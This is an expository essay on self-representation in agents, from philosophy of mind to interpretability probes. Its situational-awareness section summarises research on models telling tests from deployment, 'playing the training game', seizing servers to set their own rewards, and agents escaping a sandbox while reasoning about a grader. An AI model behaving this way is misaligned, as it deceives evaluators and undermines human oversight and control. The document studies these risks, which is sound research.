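Perception can leave out the perceiver in the same way. Van Leeuwen (2012), in *Perry on Self-Knowledge*, gives the example of a cat pouncing on a mouse. The cat needs to know how far the mouse is from her, so her perception must carry some information about her own position. But she doesn't see herself and presumably has no concept of herself. Perry calls this agent-relative knowledge. Some of it concerns only the agent, such as the feeling of a tense shoulder. That feeling has no component representing the person whose shoulder it is, yet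 that person can't be wrong about whose it is.

Beckermann shows how a computer program could store such knowledge. He starts with SHRDLU, an early AI program that rearranged blocks in a simulated world. SHRDLU recorded the position of everything in world coordinates, including its own hand, which might be at (2, 5, 7). To grasp a block, it had to compare the hand's position with the block's. A program could instead record that an apple is half a metre away at an angle of 8 degrees, as `(place object-a (0.5 8°))`. This is a fact about the apple and the agent, but the entry has no symbol for the agent. The entry "pain in the left knee" doesn't need one either, as long as the program never records pains in anyone else's knee.

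The maze agent's row and column are world coordinates, like the position of SHRDLU's hand. An agent that responded only to what was in front of it, such as a door two tiles ahead, would not need them. If the maze agent does use them, a likely reason is that it also remembers where other things are on the same map, such as a door it passed earlier, and has to find its way back. Its own position would then be one item among several on that map. This representation is richer than the one the cat needs, but it still doesn't need a label. The network only has to distinguish the agent's position from the door's, which it could do by using different activations for each.

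### Self-concernment without self-reference

Perry held that the Z-landers' report as a whole refers to Z-land. Otherwise, he argued, the report would be incomplete and have no definite truth value. But De Sá Pereira sees no reason to say that the residents refer to Z-land, since they can't tell it apart from other countries or pick it out on a map. He compares them to people before the European voyages of discovery, who could tell the time without referring to a time zone.

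De Sá Pereira proposes instead that the content of such a report has a gap in it, making it what logicians call a propositional function. An animal that sees a predator approaching has an experience with the content "that predator is coming towards x". This content is true or false relative to the animal having the experience, so the experience concerns the animal without referring to it. He calls this self-concernment without self-reference.

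The philosopher Christopher Peacocke defends an intermediate view, that of a self-representation too basic to count as a concept. One of his arguments starts with a creature that registers both that there is a pond to its left and that it is running straight ahead. He argues that to combine these as facts about one subject, the creature needs something like a file on itself in which it can enter both.

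De sá Pereira answers with the philosopher Gareth Evans's Generality Constraint, which says that someone who has a concept of an individual must be able to combine it with any of the predicates she has. He argues that if an animal's behaviour is good evidence that it thinks "that predator is coming towards me", the behaviour is equally good evidence that it thinks "I am in danger" and "I must run", in which case the animal has a self-concept. If the behaviour is not good evidence for such thoughts, the content with a gap explains it just as well. He leaves the question of which animals have self-concepts to empirical research, and denies only that there is a middle level.

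The maze agent also has to combine facts, since it should operate the locked door when it is at the door and has the key. While it is alone, its network can represent "at the door" and "has the key" without representing which agent they are about, and the combination will always be correct. If a second agent is added, one agent may be at the door while the other has the key. A network that registers only that someone is at the door and someone has the key will then make mistakes, so it needs to track which facts belong to the same agent. Peacocke's argument for a file therefore has force here, but only because the facts could be about either of two agents.

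### Taylor's case for an explicit self-representation

The philosopher Kenneth Taylor thinks that selves depend on explicit self-representations. In his view, a self is just an animal or artifact that can represent itself in a special way. In *Selfhood as Self-Representation*, he points out that you and he can both represent the human being Ken Taylor, but only he can do so with a self-representation. It counts as a self-representation because of its role in his mind, where it helps to integrate his thoughts at a given moment, connects them with his past and future thoughts, and separates him from other selves.

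Taylor does not posit unarticulated constituents. He believes that people think in an inner language, and he regards theories that rely on such constituents as not fully committed to that idea. He grants that this disagreement may be merely verbal.

Taylor's main argument concerns contradictory beliefs. Two people can go on disagreeing about whether a door is locked, but one person who believes both that it is locked and that it isn't is under rational pressure to give up one of those beliefs. Taylor explains this pressure by saying that she represents both beliefs as her own. He sees no obvious reason why the beliefs couldn't coexist in her brain without rational conflict if she represented neither as hers.

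According to Taylor, representing oneself as oneself takes more than a name for oneself, though names have one of the required features. Two uses of the name "Cicero" purport to refer to the same person, whereas two uses of "that man" leave this open. Taylor calls expressions like "Cicero" devices of explicit co-reference. He argues that each of us has a special device of this kind in thought, an inner "I think", whose occurrences all purport to refer to the same thinker. A mental name for oneself does not play this role, because it presents its bearer as one might present any other object.

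This view disagrees with Anderson and Perlis less than it seems to. Their robot represents itself with the name "JP-B4", but that name has a special connection to the robot's sensors and controls, which ordinary names don't have. Taylor, Anderson and Perlis all agree that a self-representation is special because of its role, not because of what it refers to, but they describe different roles. Anderson and Perlis are mainly interested in action, and Taylor in how thoughts rationally bear on one another.

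Defenders of the implicit view have a good reply to the argument from contradiction, which is that a program can detect a conflict between "the door is locked" and "the door is not locked" in a robot's knowledge base without any record of whose beliefs these are. But the robot needs such a record once it also stores what others believe. Anderson and Perlis illustrate this with a team of rescue robots that have direct access to one another's perceptions and beliefs. One robot has to run from an oncoming train, while another has to keep still because of a prowling tiger. If the robots mix these beliefs without marking whose they are, the first may stand still and be crushed, and the second may run and be mauled.

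Integration over time can also happen without a label. The maze agent's memory state can carry information about its position at step 5 into its estimate at step 6, and nothing in the network has to represent that the same agent was present at both steps. Taylor could object that this connection is merely causal and that he is talking about rational ones. That seems fair, but he accepts that states can affect one another causally without any self-representation, and causal connections are enough for an agent that only has to reach a green square.

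### When the same fact calls for different responses

In all these cases, the need for a mark depends on whether the system must ever respond differently to the same fact about itself and about another. For example, JP-B4 should drive to the shop if it is leaking, but if KQ-C5 is leaking, JP-B4 should tow it there. Anderson and Perlis treat it as a general principle that a system that must respond differently must have some way to register the difference. The Z-landers learn to name their country for the same kind of reason.

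Beckermann describes how an agent might acquire a representation of itself in this way. His imaginary agent, AL, at first records only where things are relative to itself, and has no name for itself. But AL lives among other agents, and to predict what they will do, it has to record what they believe and want. One day a neighbour, object-111, wants food from AL. AL can't record this wish in the old way, so it introduces a new name, object-100:

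`(wants object-111 (gives-food object-100 object-111))`

At first, object-100 is a name like any other. AL could also have a second name for itself without realising it. If it saw itself in a mirror with a bear behind it, it might call the figure in the mirror object-213 and fail to turn around. According to Beckermann, object-100 becomes a real self-representation once AL connects it with its older, nameless records. The entry "pain in the knee" must come to play the same role as "object-100 has a pain in the knee". Information from AL's own body is then recorded under the name object-100, and what is recorded there has an immediate effect on AL's actions.

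Perry's account of the ordinary human case is very similar. He says each person has a self-notion, which Van Leeuwen describes as a link between two kinds of ability. The self-notion collects what the person learns in ways that normally inform people about themselves, such as feeling a pain or looking around to see where they are. It also motivates actions that normally affect the person who performs them, such as lifting a cup to their lips.

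Van Leeuwen imagines John Perry with amnesia, sitting at an airport. He hears an announcement asking John Perry to come to gate 27A but stays in his seat. He knows that he is at gate 27A and has a white beard, and he gradually learns that John Perry is a philosopher with a white beard who should be near gate 27A. When he notices how well the two sets of facts match, he connects what he knows about John Perry to his self-notion, and the announcement gives him a reason to get up.

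There is a lot of agreement about what an explicit self-representation would be. It would receive information about the system's own body, guide the system's own actions, and connect both with facts that the system could also represent about others. The disagreement is mostly about which systems have or need one. For an agent alone in a maze, the implicit view is more convincing. We can see from outside that the row and column are the agent's own, but the agent can do its task without representing this. This doesn't refute Immertreu and colleagues, because their definition of a self-model never required the agent to mark the state as its own.

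An agent among others doesn't always need a symbol for itself, however. In the NetHack room with monsters, it matters whether the agent or a monster is on the staircase. But the agent was always at the centre of its view, so the network could learn to treat the central square differently without any general representation of itself. Anderson and Perlis accept that a system can register the difference in many ways, and recommend separate tokens as a particularly flexible one.

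Evans's test suggests how to look for more than this. Suppose two agents share the maze, and one agent's network has a single pattern of activations for "has the key", which it can combine with a pattern for either agent. If one combination makes the agent go to the door and the other makes it wait, we would have found something that works much like the token "JP-B4". The evidence would be stronger if the same agent pattern also combined with patterns for "is at the door" and "is blocked". If the network instead used unrelated patterns for its own key and the other agent's key, it could tell the two situations apart but would have no general way of representing itself. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter would have to vary which agent each fact is about. Something related happens when robots have to pick out their own body among others.

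### Does a first-person representation require consciousness?

Anderson and Perlis chose a robot partly to keep consciousness out of the discussion, and their conditions involve tokens and actions but not experience. Other philosophers think that representing oneself as oneself may require more. *Artificial Intelligence Systems, Responsibility and Agential Self-Awareness* (Farina, 2022) builds on Miguel Ángel Sebastián's 2021 argument about whether AI systems could be morally responsible. To be responsible for an action, an agent must be aware that it is the one performing it, and Sebastián argues that this awareness requires a first-person representation.

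Sebastián concludes that first-person representation is the one requirement for responsibility that there is reason to doubt AI systems could meet. Some theories explain it in terms of conscious experience, and if they are right, nobody can yet say whether an AI system could have it. Sebastián is wary of explaining one mysterious thing by another that is even more mysterious. His own earlier work explains basic first-person representation in terms of self-maintenance, the way living things preserve the conditions they need to continue existing. He sees no reason in principle why an artificial system couldn't maintain itself too, but he leaves open whether AI systems could meet the requirement until there is a satisfactory theory of first-person representation.

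Farina argues that an agent must have a minimal self before it can represent itself as acting. By this she means a sense of ownership, in which one feels one's experiences to be one's own without having to reflect on them. She gives the example of Eva, who throws a cricket ball at a shop window without being aware that she is the one throwing it. A recording could show that Eva did it, but it would seem unreasonable to hold her morally responsible. Because a sense of ownership seems to involve the ability to sense, Farina thinks that whether AI systems can have a minimal self depends on whether they can have phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be them. She also suggests that they might need bodies similar to living ones.

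On Farina's account, JP-B4 could meet all three of Anderson and Perlis's conditions and still lack what a first-person representation presupposes. Yet the robot can discover that the leak it has been tracking is its own and stop looking for another robot, which is what Perry's story seemed to require the essential indexical for. If consciousness is also needed, first-person representation must involve something that this change in behaviour doesn't capture. Eva's case gives some reason to think that moral responsibility requires this additional element, but it is much weaker evidence that a self-model requires it.

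## Situational awareness as knowledge of being a trained system

Language models learn from text that describes how companies train and test language models, and what happens to the models that fail. A model could learn these facts without applying them to itself. If it does apply them to itself, it has situational awareness, which is usually the kind of self-model that matters in AI safety. A system could have situational awareness without a body or position to track.

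### Playing the training game

In *“Situational Awareness” Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, a talk to other AI researchers, Cotra (2023) described a model that knows it is a machine-learning model and understands how its training works. Such a model would have some idea of what its training data looks like, what its developer wants it for, and how human raters choose between its answers. It could use this understanding to earn more reward. Cotra called the concept of situational awareness vague and expected it to be divided into several more specific things to measure.

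She expected models to acquire this knowledge because it is useful. A chatbot that can explain that its training ended last year, so it has no information about recent events, is more helpful than one that invents them. Developers therefore reward models for getting such facts right.

Cotra was worried about what she called playing the training game. Suppose a model is trying to maximise its reward. While people control the servers and can retrain it, its best strategy is mostly to be helpful. If it later gets the chance to seize the servers and set its own rewards, its best strategy may change abruptly. A model that can tell these situations apart could behave well until bad behaviour would get it more reward. Cotra thought that many other goals would produce the same pattern. The model would mainly need to track how much control people have over it, rather than whether it has been released,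 because developers can still retrain a released model.

This makes good test results hard to interpret. In one of Cotra's invented examples, a model with 10 billion parameters needs tens of thousands of training examples to stop flattering users, a model ten times larger needs 1,000, and a model with 10 trillion parameters needs about three. These results could mean that larger models are naturally inclined to behave safely, or that they are quicker to work out what their testers want to see.

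Some of what Cotra described in future systems has since appeared. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that its recent models can distinguish training from deployment. It also cites OpenAI's account of a cybersecurity test in which its agents escaped their sandbox and hacked into Hugging Face's servers while reasoning about how to satisfy the program that would grade them.

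Models do not always say so when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus that the UK AI Security Institute had examined. When the institute asked afterwards, version 4.5 identified tests 12.5 percent of the time and version 4.6 did so 45.5 percent of the time, but the rate at which they mentioned being tested unprompted fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent. It is less clear how much recognising a test changes what a model does. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which such changes had little effect on the models' answers.

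### The definitions of 2023 and 2024

Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, gave a definition with three conditions. A model is situationally aware if:

1. It knows in technical detail how people develop models like it, from training to deployment.
2. It can recognise which of these stages it is in now, provided that the stages differ in some way it could detect.
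3. This knowledge is self-locating, meaning that the model takes it to be about itself.

The third condition is Perry's supermarket problem applied to models. Berglund and colleagues point out that a model could know which answers earn language models a high score on a safety test and still not give those answers, because it hasn't connected this fact with its own answers.

"Taken out of context: On measuring situational awareness in LLMs" reports experiments on an ability that the definition of situational awareness depends on. The researchers trained GPT-3 and LLaMA-1, two early language models, on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. One description stated that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German, and another that the company Latent AI makes Pangolin. The researchers then asked the models how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to a question about the weather, without mentioning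 German. The models failed if the training text repeated each description in the same words. When it contained many paraphrases, they had some success even at combining the two facts, and larger models did better.

So a model can act on something it read in training without a reminder in the prompt. But the prompt specified whose behaviour to imitate. The model never had to work out that it was itself Pangolin, so the experiment did not test the third condition. Berglund and colleagues thought that the basic models of the time, at the level of GPT-3, met neither the second condition nor the third.

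A year later, Laine and colleagues published a benchmark called the Situational Awareness Dataset. According to the survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), it has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories, including questions that ask a model to tell test inputs from deployment inputs. The survey's own definition of situational awareness, which draws on Laine, Berglund and others, requires a model to know about itself, draw conclusions about its situation and act on them. Including action brings the idea closer to Anderson and Perlis's account of self-representation.

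### A definition that includes a vacuum cleaner

Some definitions are much wider. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of the risks of general-purpose AI, defines situational awareness as a system's ability to understand its context and environment and use this to guide its actions. Its examples range from a basic case, a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and estimates its own path, to a system with a sophisticated understanding of whether it is in training, under evaluation or in use.

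They then list three things such awareness can cover: the physical or digital environment, the system's context, and the user. The context includes the system's stage of development, its abilities and limits, and the techniques its developers trained it with. Awareness of the user includes what the user expects and perhaps their age or politics.

The same catalogue's entry on benchmarks for situational awareness defines the term more narrowly. A model must internally represent that it is a machine-learning model, and must be able to infer or act on relevant facts, such as whether it is in training. A robot vacuum cleaner with a good map meets the broader definition in the other entry but not this one.

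The wide sense of "situational awareness" is reasonable. *AI Awareness*, a survey by Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), defines situational awareness as keeping an accurate representation of the external environment and anticipating how it will change. It treats self-awareness separately and includes in it a sense of owning one's body and perceiving its internal state. By this classification, an agent's representation of its own hit points would be a better candidate for self-awareness than for situational awareness. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* describes SA-Bench, a benchmark that covers perceiving an environment, understanding a situation and predicting how it will develop. Two benchmarks for "situational awareness" can therefore measure quite different abilities.

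This can easily lead to a false report. Suppose further work shows that the NetHack agents use the position code found by Immertreu and colleagues to choose their moves. One writer could then correctly say that the agents have basic situational awareness in the wide sense. A second writer, who knows the phrase from AI safety, might paraphrase this as saying that the agents can tell when they are in training. Nobody has measured whether they can. The probes predicted x and y coordinates, and every recording came from an agent that had finished training.

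The ambiguity could also get into regulation. Gipiškis and colleagues wrote their entries for safety standards and put them in the public domain so that standards could use them directly. A standard that required developers to report situational awareness might apply to every robot with a map or only to systems that recognise when they are being tested, depending on which entry its drafters copied.

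### Five levels without a body

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, divide situational awareness into five levels and say that they follow Berglund and Laine:

1. Self recognition: the system can identify itself as an AI or a language model.
2. Context recognition: it can tell one setting from another, such as a test from ordinary use.
3. Training awareness: it understands something of its training procedure, its reward and the constraints its designers gave it.
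4. Strategic awareness: it reasons about how its outputs will affect its own future, for instance whether developers will modify it.
5. Self modelling: it predicts its own behaviour and the limits of its reasoning, and considers what it would do in other circumstances.

The list does not include body tracking. A robot arm could model its joints perfectly without reaching level 1, and a chatbot with no body could reach level 2. A position code does not count as partial success at level 1 either, because no amount of detail about where an agent is would provide the information that it is an AI.

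Level 5, predicting one's own behaviour, comes closest to the other kinds of self-model because it requires a model of one's own policy. Its place at the top is questionable, since a system might predict its own moves quite well without any idea that it is an AI, so the abilities needn't develop in the listed order.

Sahoo and colleagues argue that better reasoning about the outside world will inevitably bring better reasoning about oneself, because the rules of logic are the same for every subject. One of their examples begins with the premise that models trained on human ratings produce outputs that people prefer. The model observes, "I consistently produce such outputs", and concludes that its developers probably trained it on human ratings. They present this as a deduction, but something else could have caused the same outputs, so it isn't deductively valid and is better understood as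 an inference to a likely explanation.

The central theorem of Sahoo and colleagues also depends heavily on the observation about "I", because it assumes that the system already has some premises about itself. Logic alone can't supply the first one, as Perry's story shows. This is a fair assumption for current language models, since developers train them to describe themselves as AI. The maze agent has no premises about itself or about training, so better reasoning wouldn't take it to level 1. It is a separate question whether an AI that learns from a restricted set of texts would pick up such premises.

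### Does the probe detect a test, or text that looks like one?

Asking a model whether it is being tested may itself reveal that it is, so some researchers look in its activations for signs that it recognizes a test. A probe can learn to separate test prompts from ordinary ones, but its training labels usually record where the researchers found each prompt, not whether the model recognized it as a test. Much the same difficulty arises with the maze agent.

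Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They built each probe from the average difference between the model's activations on contrasting texts from testing and deployment contexts. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random test prompt as more test-like than a random deployment prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

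The probe used for most of the analysis scored 0.816 on prompts from Laine's dataset, compared with 0.517 for random probes and 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length. The team had picked the best of 80 layers using those same prompts, which probably inflated the probe's score somewhat, but the gap is large. The probe also classed 94.2 percent of prompts from one safety test and all the prompts from another as test-like. However, it tended to mistake real users' maths questions for tests when they resembled benchmark problems.

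Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, followed up on this kind of mistake in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. She varied the purpose and format of prompts separately. Benchmark questions served as formatted tests, and real users' messages as casual deployment prompts. For formatted deployment prompts, she had a language model rewrite users' messages as multiple-choice or structured word problems. For casual test prompts, she used the opening lines of conversations from a dialogue benchmark. She trained one set of probes only on benchmark questions and ordinary messages, as is usual, and another on all four groups. The table shows the percentage of prompts that a probe of each kind classed as evaluation, at one layer of the network.

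| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Casual lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Users' messages | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Users' messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The usual probe had learned to recognise the layout of a benchmark. Prompt length doesn't explain this, because Devbunova matched prompt lengths across the two training groups. Formal wording doesn't explain it either, because the probe classed almost none of the users' messages as evaluation when they were rewritten in an academic tone.

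Devbunova takes the second column as a sign that a probe can learn the real distinction once format no longer predicts the answer. That may be too generous, because all the casual test prompts came from a single dataset, in both training and testing, and the probe could have learned to recognise that dataset. It is also unclear why the opening line of an everyday conversation should make a model think it is being tested. The experiment is strong evidence against the usual probes but much weaker evidence that the better-trained ones detect awareness of a test.

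### When the probe and the model disagree

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what a probe detects in a model with what the model then writes. They tested six open models and built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator. At each model's best layer, the probe separated ordinary chats from questions in an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7. Another language model then rated 3,000 outputs from each tested model for signs that the tested model knew it was being evaluated. At least 93.9 percent of each model's outputs showed none.

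Models didn't reliably mention a test on the prompts that the probe scored as most test-like. The correlation between the probe's scores and the scores for mentioning a test stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models the peak correlation was lower than that for a random direction in the activations. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed activations towards the "AI evaluator" side, models wrote about being tested more often, raising the average rating by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

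This shows that the direction can influence what a model writes, but not that the model normally uses it to recognise tests. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that such interventions have a general problem, because pushing activations in a meaningful direction also makes related words more likely. A model pushed towards "evaluator" may write about evaluation for the same reason that one pushed towards "ocean" may write about ships.

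Checking a probe properly would require labeling each prompt by whether the model itself took it for a test. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create such labels by training Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents about a fictional family of AI models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most talk of evaluation from the model's reasoning but kept the symbol.

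The symbol depends on more than the format of the question. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, it appeared in 99.7 percent of answers, but in only 0.1 percent when the instructions said that this was not an evaluation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the rate rose from 5.0 to 94.3 percent when the instructions said that this was an evaluation. The label is imperfect, since the symbol almost never appeared in one test where the model acted as an agent using tools, even when the instructions announced an evaluation.

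The team then tested whether ten probes, all built on the original model, could predict the symbol before it appeared. The best had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four sets of prompts and did no better than chance on two of them. Probes built from contrasting prompts, like the one Heidari and colleagues used, had medians between 0.45 and 0.56. One of these scored 0.931 on a set of reasoning puzzles, but each prompt in that set began with one of two words, and the first word alone predicted the symbol with a score of 0.973.

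### A signal from training itself

All these probes look for cues that come from a prompt, but Fornasiere and colleagues studied dropout, a cue that comes from the training process itself. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training so that a network doesn't come to rely on any one of them. Developers switch it off once the model is in use, so a model that detected dropout in its own activations would have a clue that it was in training, regardless of the prompt.

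Researchers applied dropout or random noise to one of two sentences and asked eight language models which sentence had changed. All eight could do this well at some strength of the disturbance, and most reached perfect accuracy. Naming the type of disturbance was much harder. Two models named it more accurately as either disturbance grew stronger, whether the labels were "dropout" and "noise" or synonyms. None of 50 unrelated pairs of labels, such as "X" and "Y", produced this pattern. As far as their technical reports show, none of the eight had been trained with either disturbance.

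Fornasiere and colleagues note that a simple probe should easily tell dropout from noise in the activations. They are puzzled by how a model connects the difference with the meaning of the words. The same point applies to simpler agents. If the maze agent had trained with dropout, a probe could probably tell its training runs from its later ones, because dropout would set many of its activations to zero during training. The probe would work even though the agent has no idea what training is.

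### The evidence each claim needs

Claims about an agent's knowledge of itself range from the claim that it tracks its location to the claim that it knows it was trained, and evidence for one often doesn't support the next.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| It tracks its location | A probe beats the baselines, including the same probe on the raw observations and on an untrained network |
| It uses its location | Changing the encoded location changes its moves as expected |
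| It represents the location as its own | It responds differently to the same fact about itself and about another agent |
| It recognises material from tests | It separates test prompts from others when format, length and dataset don't give the answer away |
| It recognises that it is under test now | Its response changes with its own role while the test material stays the same |
| It knows that it is a trained system | It applies general facts about such systems to itself in cases where nobody taught it the answer |
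| It knows that it is in training now | It detects the difference between training and use, and draws the right conclusions for itself |

To check whether a model recognises that it is being tested, an experimenter could put the same exam question in two prompts. In the first, the model has to answer the question, and in the second, a teacher wants help with its spelling. The model is being tested only in the first. A probe that scores both prompts the same has detected the exam question rather than the model's recognition of a test. The experimenter would also have to vary the wording of both requests, or the probe might just learn to detect the word "spelling".

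The statement "I am an AI" is poor evidence that a model knows it is a trained system. As Cotra remarked, a trivial program could print it, and developers teach models to say it. She suggested the harder task of writing code that calls the model itself through its developer's programming interface. Models in 2023 could write working code of this kind but didn't reliably know how to direct it to themselves. Success would be better evidence than the statement, as long as neither the prompt nor the training data had supplied the answer.

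Knowledge of being in training now needs the most evidence. A model might react to dropout as a thermostat reacts to heat, with a fixed response to one cue. The case for knowledge would be stronger if different cues, such as dropout in one experiment and a document describing the training run in another, led the model to the same conclusions. It might conclude, for instance, that its present answers may change its weights and that a released copy would not face the same grader. Cotra's worry was that a model would also change its behaviour based on such conclusions.

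## What a successful probe shows about the agent

A successful probe shows that a researcher can work out an agent's position from its activations, though the agent's own network may never do so. "The agent represents its position" can therefore mean that the activations contain information about the position, that someone can easily read the position from them, or that the agent uses this information.

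### Information, decodability and use

Suppose the maze agent is in column 3. Three claims are possible:

1. The activations carry information about the column. They vary with it, so knowing them would narrow down where the agent is.
2. The column is decodable. A reader of a stated, simple kind can predict it from the activations.
3. The agent uses the column. Its later computation depends on this information, so it would act differently if the activations encoded another column.

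Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, define these formally. Activations φ encode a fact M if the mutual information I(φ; M) is greater than zero, which means that the two are statistically dependent. A family of readers, such as all linear probes, decodes M if at least one reader R in the family satisfies

E[ℓ(R(φ), M)] < ε,

where ℓ measures the error of a prediction and ε is the largest average error allowed. A system with output f uses M if

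P(f | do(M = m₁)) ≠ P(f | do(M = m₂))

for some pair of values, where "do" means that somebody sets M to that value instead of just observing it.

Su and Zhang prove with small examples that activations can carry information about a variable that a probe can't decode, and that a probe can decode a variable the network doesn't use. Both examples can be adapted to the maze. Let M be the agent's distance from the door, positive to the east and negative to the west, and suppose the network keeps only M². An activation of 9 carries information about M because it narrows the agent's location to 3 squares east or 3 squares west. But if the two sides are equally likely, no probe can recover the side, and the best guess at M under squared error is always 0, the same as without the activation. Now suppose the activations contain both M and an unrelated number Z, and the agent turns left whenever Z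 is positive. A probe can decode M perfectly, although M never affects the agent's moves.

This definition of use involves changing the fact itself. But moving the maze agent three squares, for example, changes both what it sees and what its memory encodes, and either change could lead it to make a different move. To find out whether the agent uses the particular code a probe has found, an experimenter needs to change only the activations.

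### A random layer that passes the test

A probe can succeed perfectly on a network that has learned nothing. Take a room of 15 by 15 squares, which has 225 cells, and give a network the agent's cell as a one-hot input x. This is a list of 225 numbers, with a 1 for the occupied cell and a 0 for every other. The input goes into a layer of 256 units with random weights that nobody has trained:

h = Ax.

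The matrix A has 256 rows and 225 columns. Since x contains a single 1, multiplying by A just picks out one column, so each cell gets its own list of 256 random numbers. If the entries of A are independent draws from a normal distribution, then with probability 1 no column is a weighted sum of the others. In other words, A almost surely has full column rank. The matrix AᵀA is then invertible, and we can define

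W = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ.

This gives WA = I, the identity matrix, so Wh = WAx = x. A linear probe with weights W identifies the right cell every time, while a random guess would be right 0.4 percent of the time. The researcher doesn't need to know A, because ordinary probe training can find suitable weights from recordings that include every cell. The layer had enough units for random weights to give each cell a distinct code.

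In this example, running the same probe on the raw input would expose the problem, since the input already includes the cell. For an agent with memory, a better baseline is a copy of the network with random weights, run through the same episodes, because even an untrained network keeps traces of earlier observations.

Control tasks, in which a probe learns arbitrary labels, also need care. If the researcher shuffles the true positions among the recorded steps, the labels no longer relate to the activations, so the probe drops to chance and the random layer wrongly appears to be spatially organised. If the researcher instead gives each cell a fixed, arbitrary colour, the probe can learn the colours perfectly, because every cell has its own code. The probe then does no better on real positions than on colours, which correctly indicates that the random layer has no spatial organisation.

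A researcher could train a probe for row and column on 200 cells and test it on the other 25. If the codes are random, the code for a new cell doesn't indicate where the cell is, so the probe fails. If the probe succeeds, neighbouring cells probably have related codes, as they would in something like a map.

### What training adds

A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, found this problem in a real network that builds molecules step by step and was trained with rewards for drug-like results. They fitted linear probes to its activations, 256 numbers per molecule, for 32,054 molecules to predict eleven chemical properties. They scored the probes for numerical properties by R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, always predicting the average scores 0, and anything worse is negative.

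The probes predicted molecular size with an R² of 0.996 and drug-likeness with an R² of 0.586. With shuffled labels they performed at chance, so they weren't just memorising. But probes on an untrained network with the same architecture reached 0.581 for drug-likeness and did slightly better on size than those on the trained network. Across all eleven properties, training never raised R² by more than 0.036. Only the trained network could produce high-scoring molecules, so training had changed it in some way that the probes did not detect. A S and colleagues used just one random initialisation, but the gaps are so small that another would be unlikely to change the conclusion.

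*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should make such comparisons routinely. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. In the paper's modern equivalent, a simple probe on a language network with random weights could predict, better than chance, whether sentences from film reviews were positive. The paper also recommends partly trained networks as baselines, since each kind helps answer a different question.

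An untrained baseline shows how much training has contributed to a probe's score, but not whether the trained network uses the information. An agent could rely heavily on a position code that random weights would have provided anyway, and a probe would score the same on the trained and untrained networks. Training could also make a fact easier to decode as a side effect, even if the agent doesn't use it.

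### Removing and replacing information

To test whether a network uses the information a probe reads, researchers change the activations while the network is running. They can remove the information, replace the activations with those from another run, or push them towards a different value. A good removal has to erase every trace of the information while leaving unrelated information alone. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that removed what probes had identified and found that a probe's accuracy needn't correspond to how much the information matters to the task.

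In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) compared what could be decoded from each layer of a vision transformer with what the network used. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and exchanges information among them. This one had 12 layers and counted black squares and rectangles in simple images with perfect accuracy. It also had a summary token, an extra set of activations that collects information from the whole image.

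They ran the network on an image with two objects and on a copy with one of the objects removed. Then they copied the activations for the shared object from the two-object run into the one-object run. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from 1 to 2, although the image patch showed the same object in both runs. These activations must have carried information about the total count, yet linear probes on object patches recovered the count only weakly at that depth. In the final layers, the probes were more than 90 percent accurate on object patches, but replacing the patches' activations no longer changed the answer. Probes on the summary token also passed 90 percent accuracy by the middle layers, but replacing its activations had an effect only near the end.

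Huang and Chang confirmed the pattern on 20 pairs of images, all with the same trained network. Part of the result follows from the network's design, since the answer comes from the summary token and the count in the object patches can no longer affect it after the last exchange of information. The summary token's lack of effect in the middle layers is harder to interpret because, as Huang and Chang suggest, later layers may still be writing information into it from the patches, which would undo the replacement. A failed intervention at one place is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use what is stored there.

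Tiwari and colleagues studied a much larger network, the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They showed it factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded its activations just before it answered "True" or "False". A probe direction from earlier research separated true from false statements very well. They wanted to find out which parts of the activations made the direction affect the model's answer.

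They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at once. This one had 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe direction, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only about 12 percent of the top features were the same in both rankings. To remove a set of features S, they subtracted their contributions from the activations h:

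h̃ = h − Σ_{i∈S} f_i d_i,

where f_i is how active feature i is and d_i is its direction. The table shows how often the model's answer then changed, averaged over five runs of 600 statements.

| What they removed | Answers that changed (%) |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1 |
| 16 features ranked high on both lists | 12.1 |
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8 |
| 16 random features | 0.7 |

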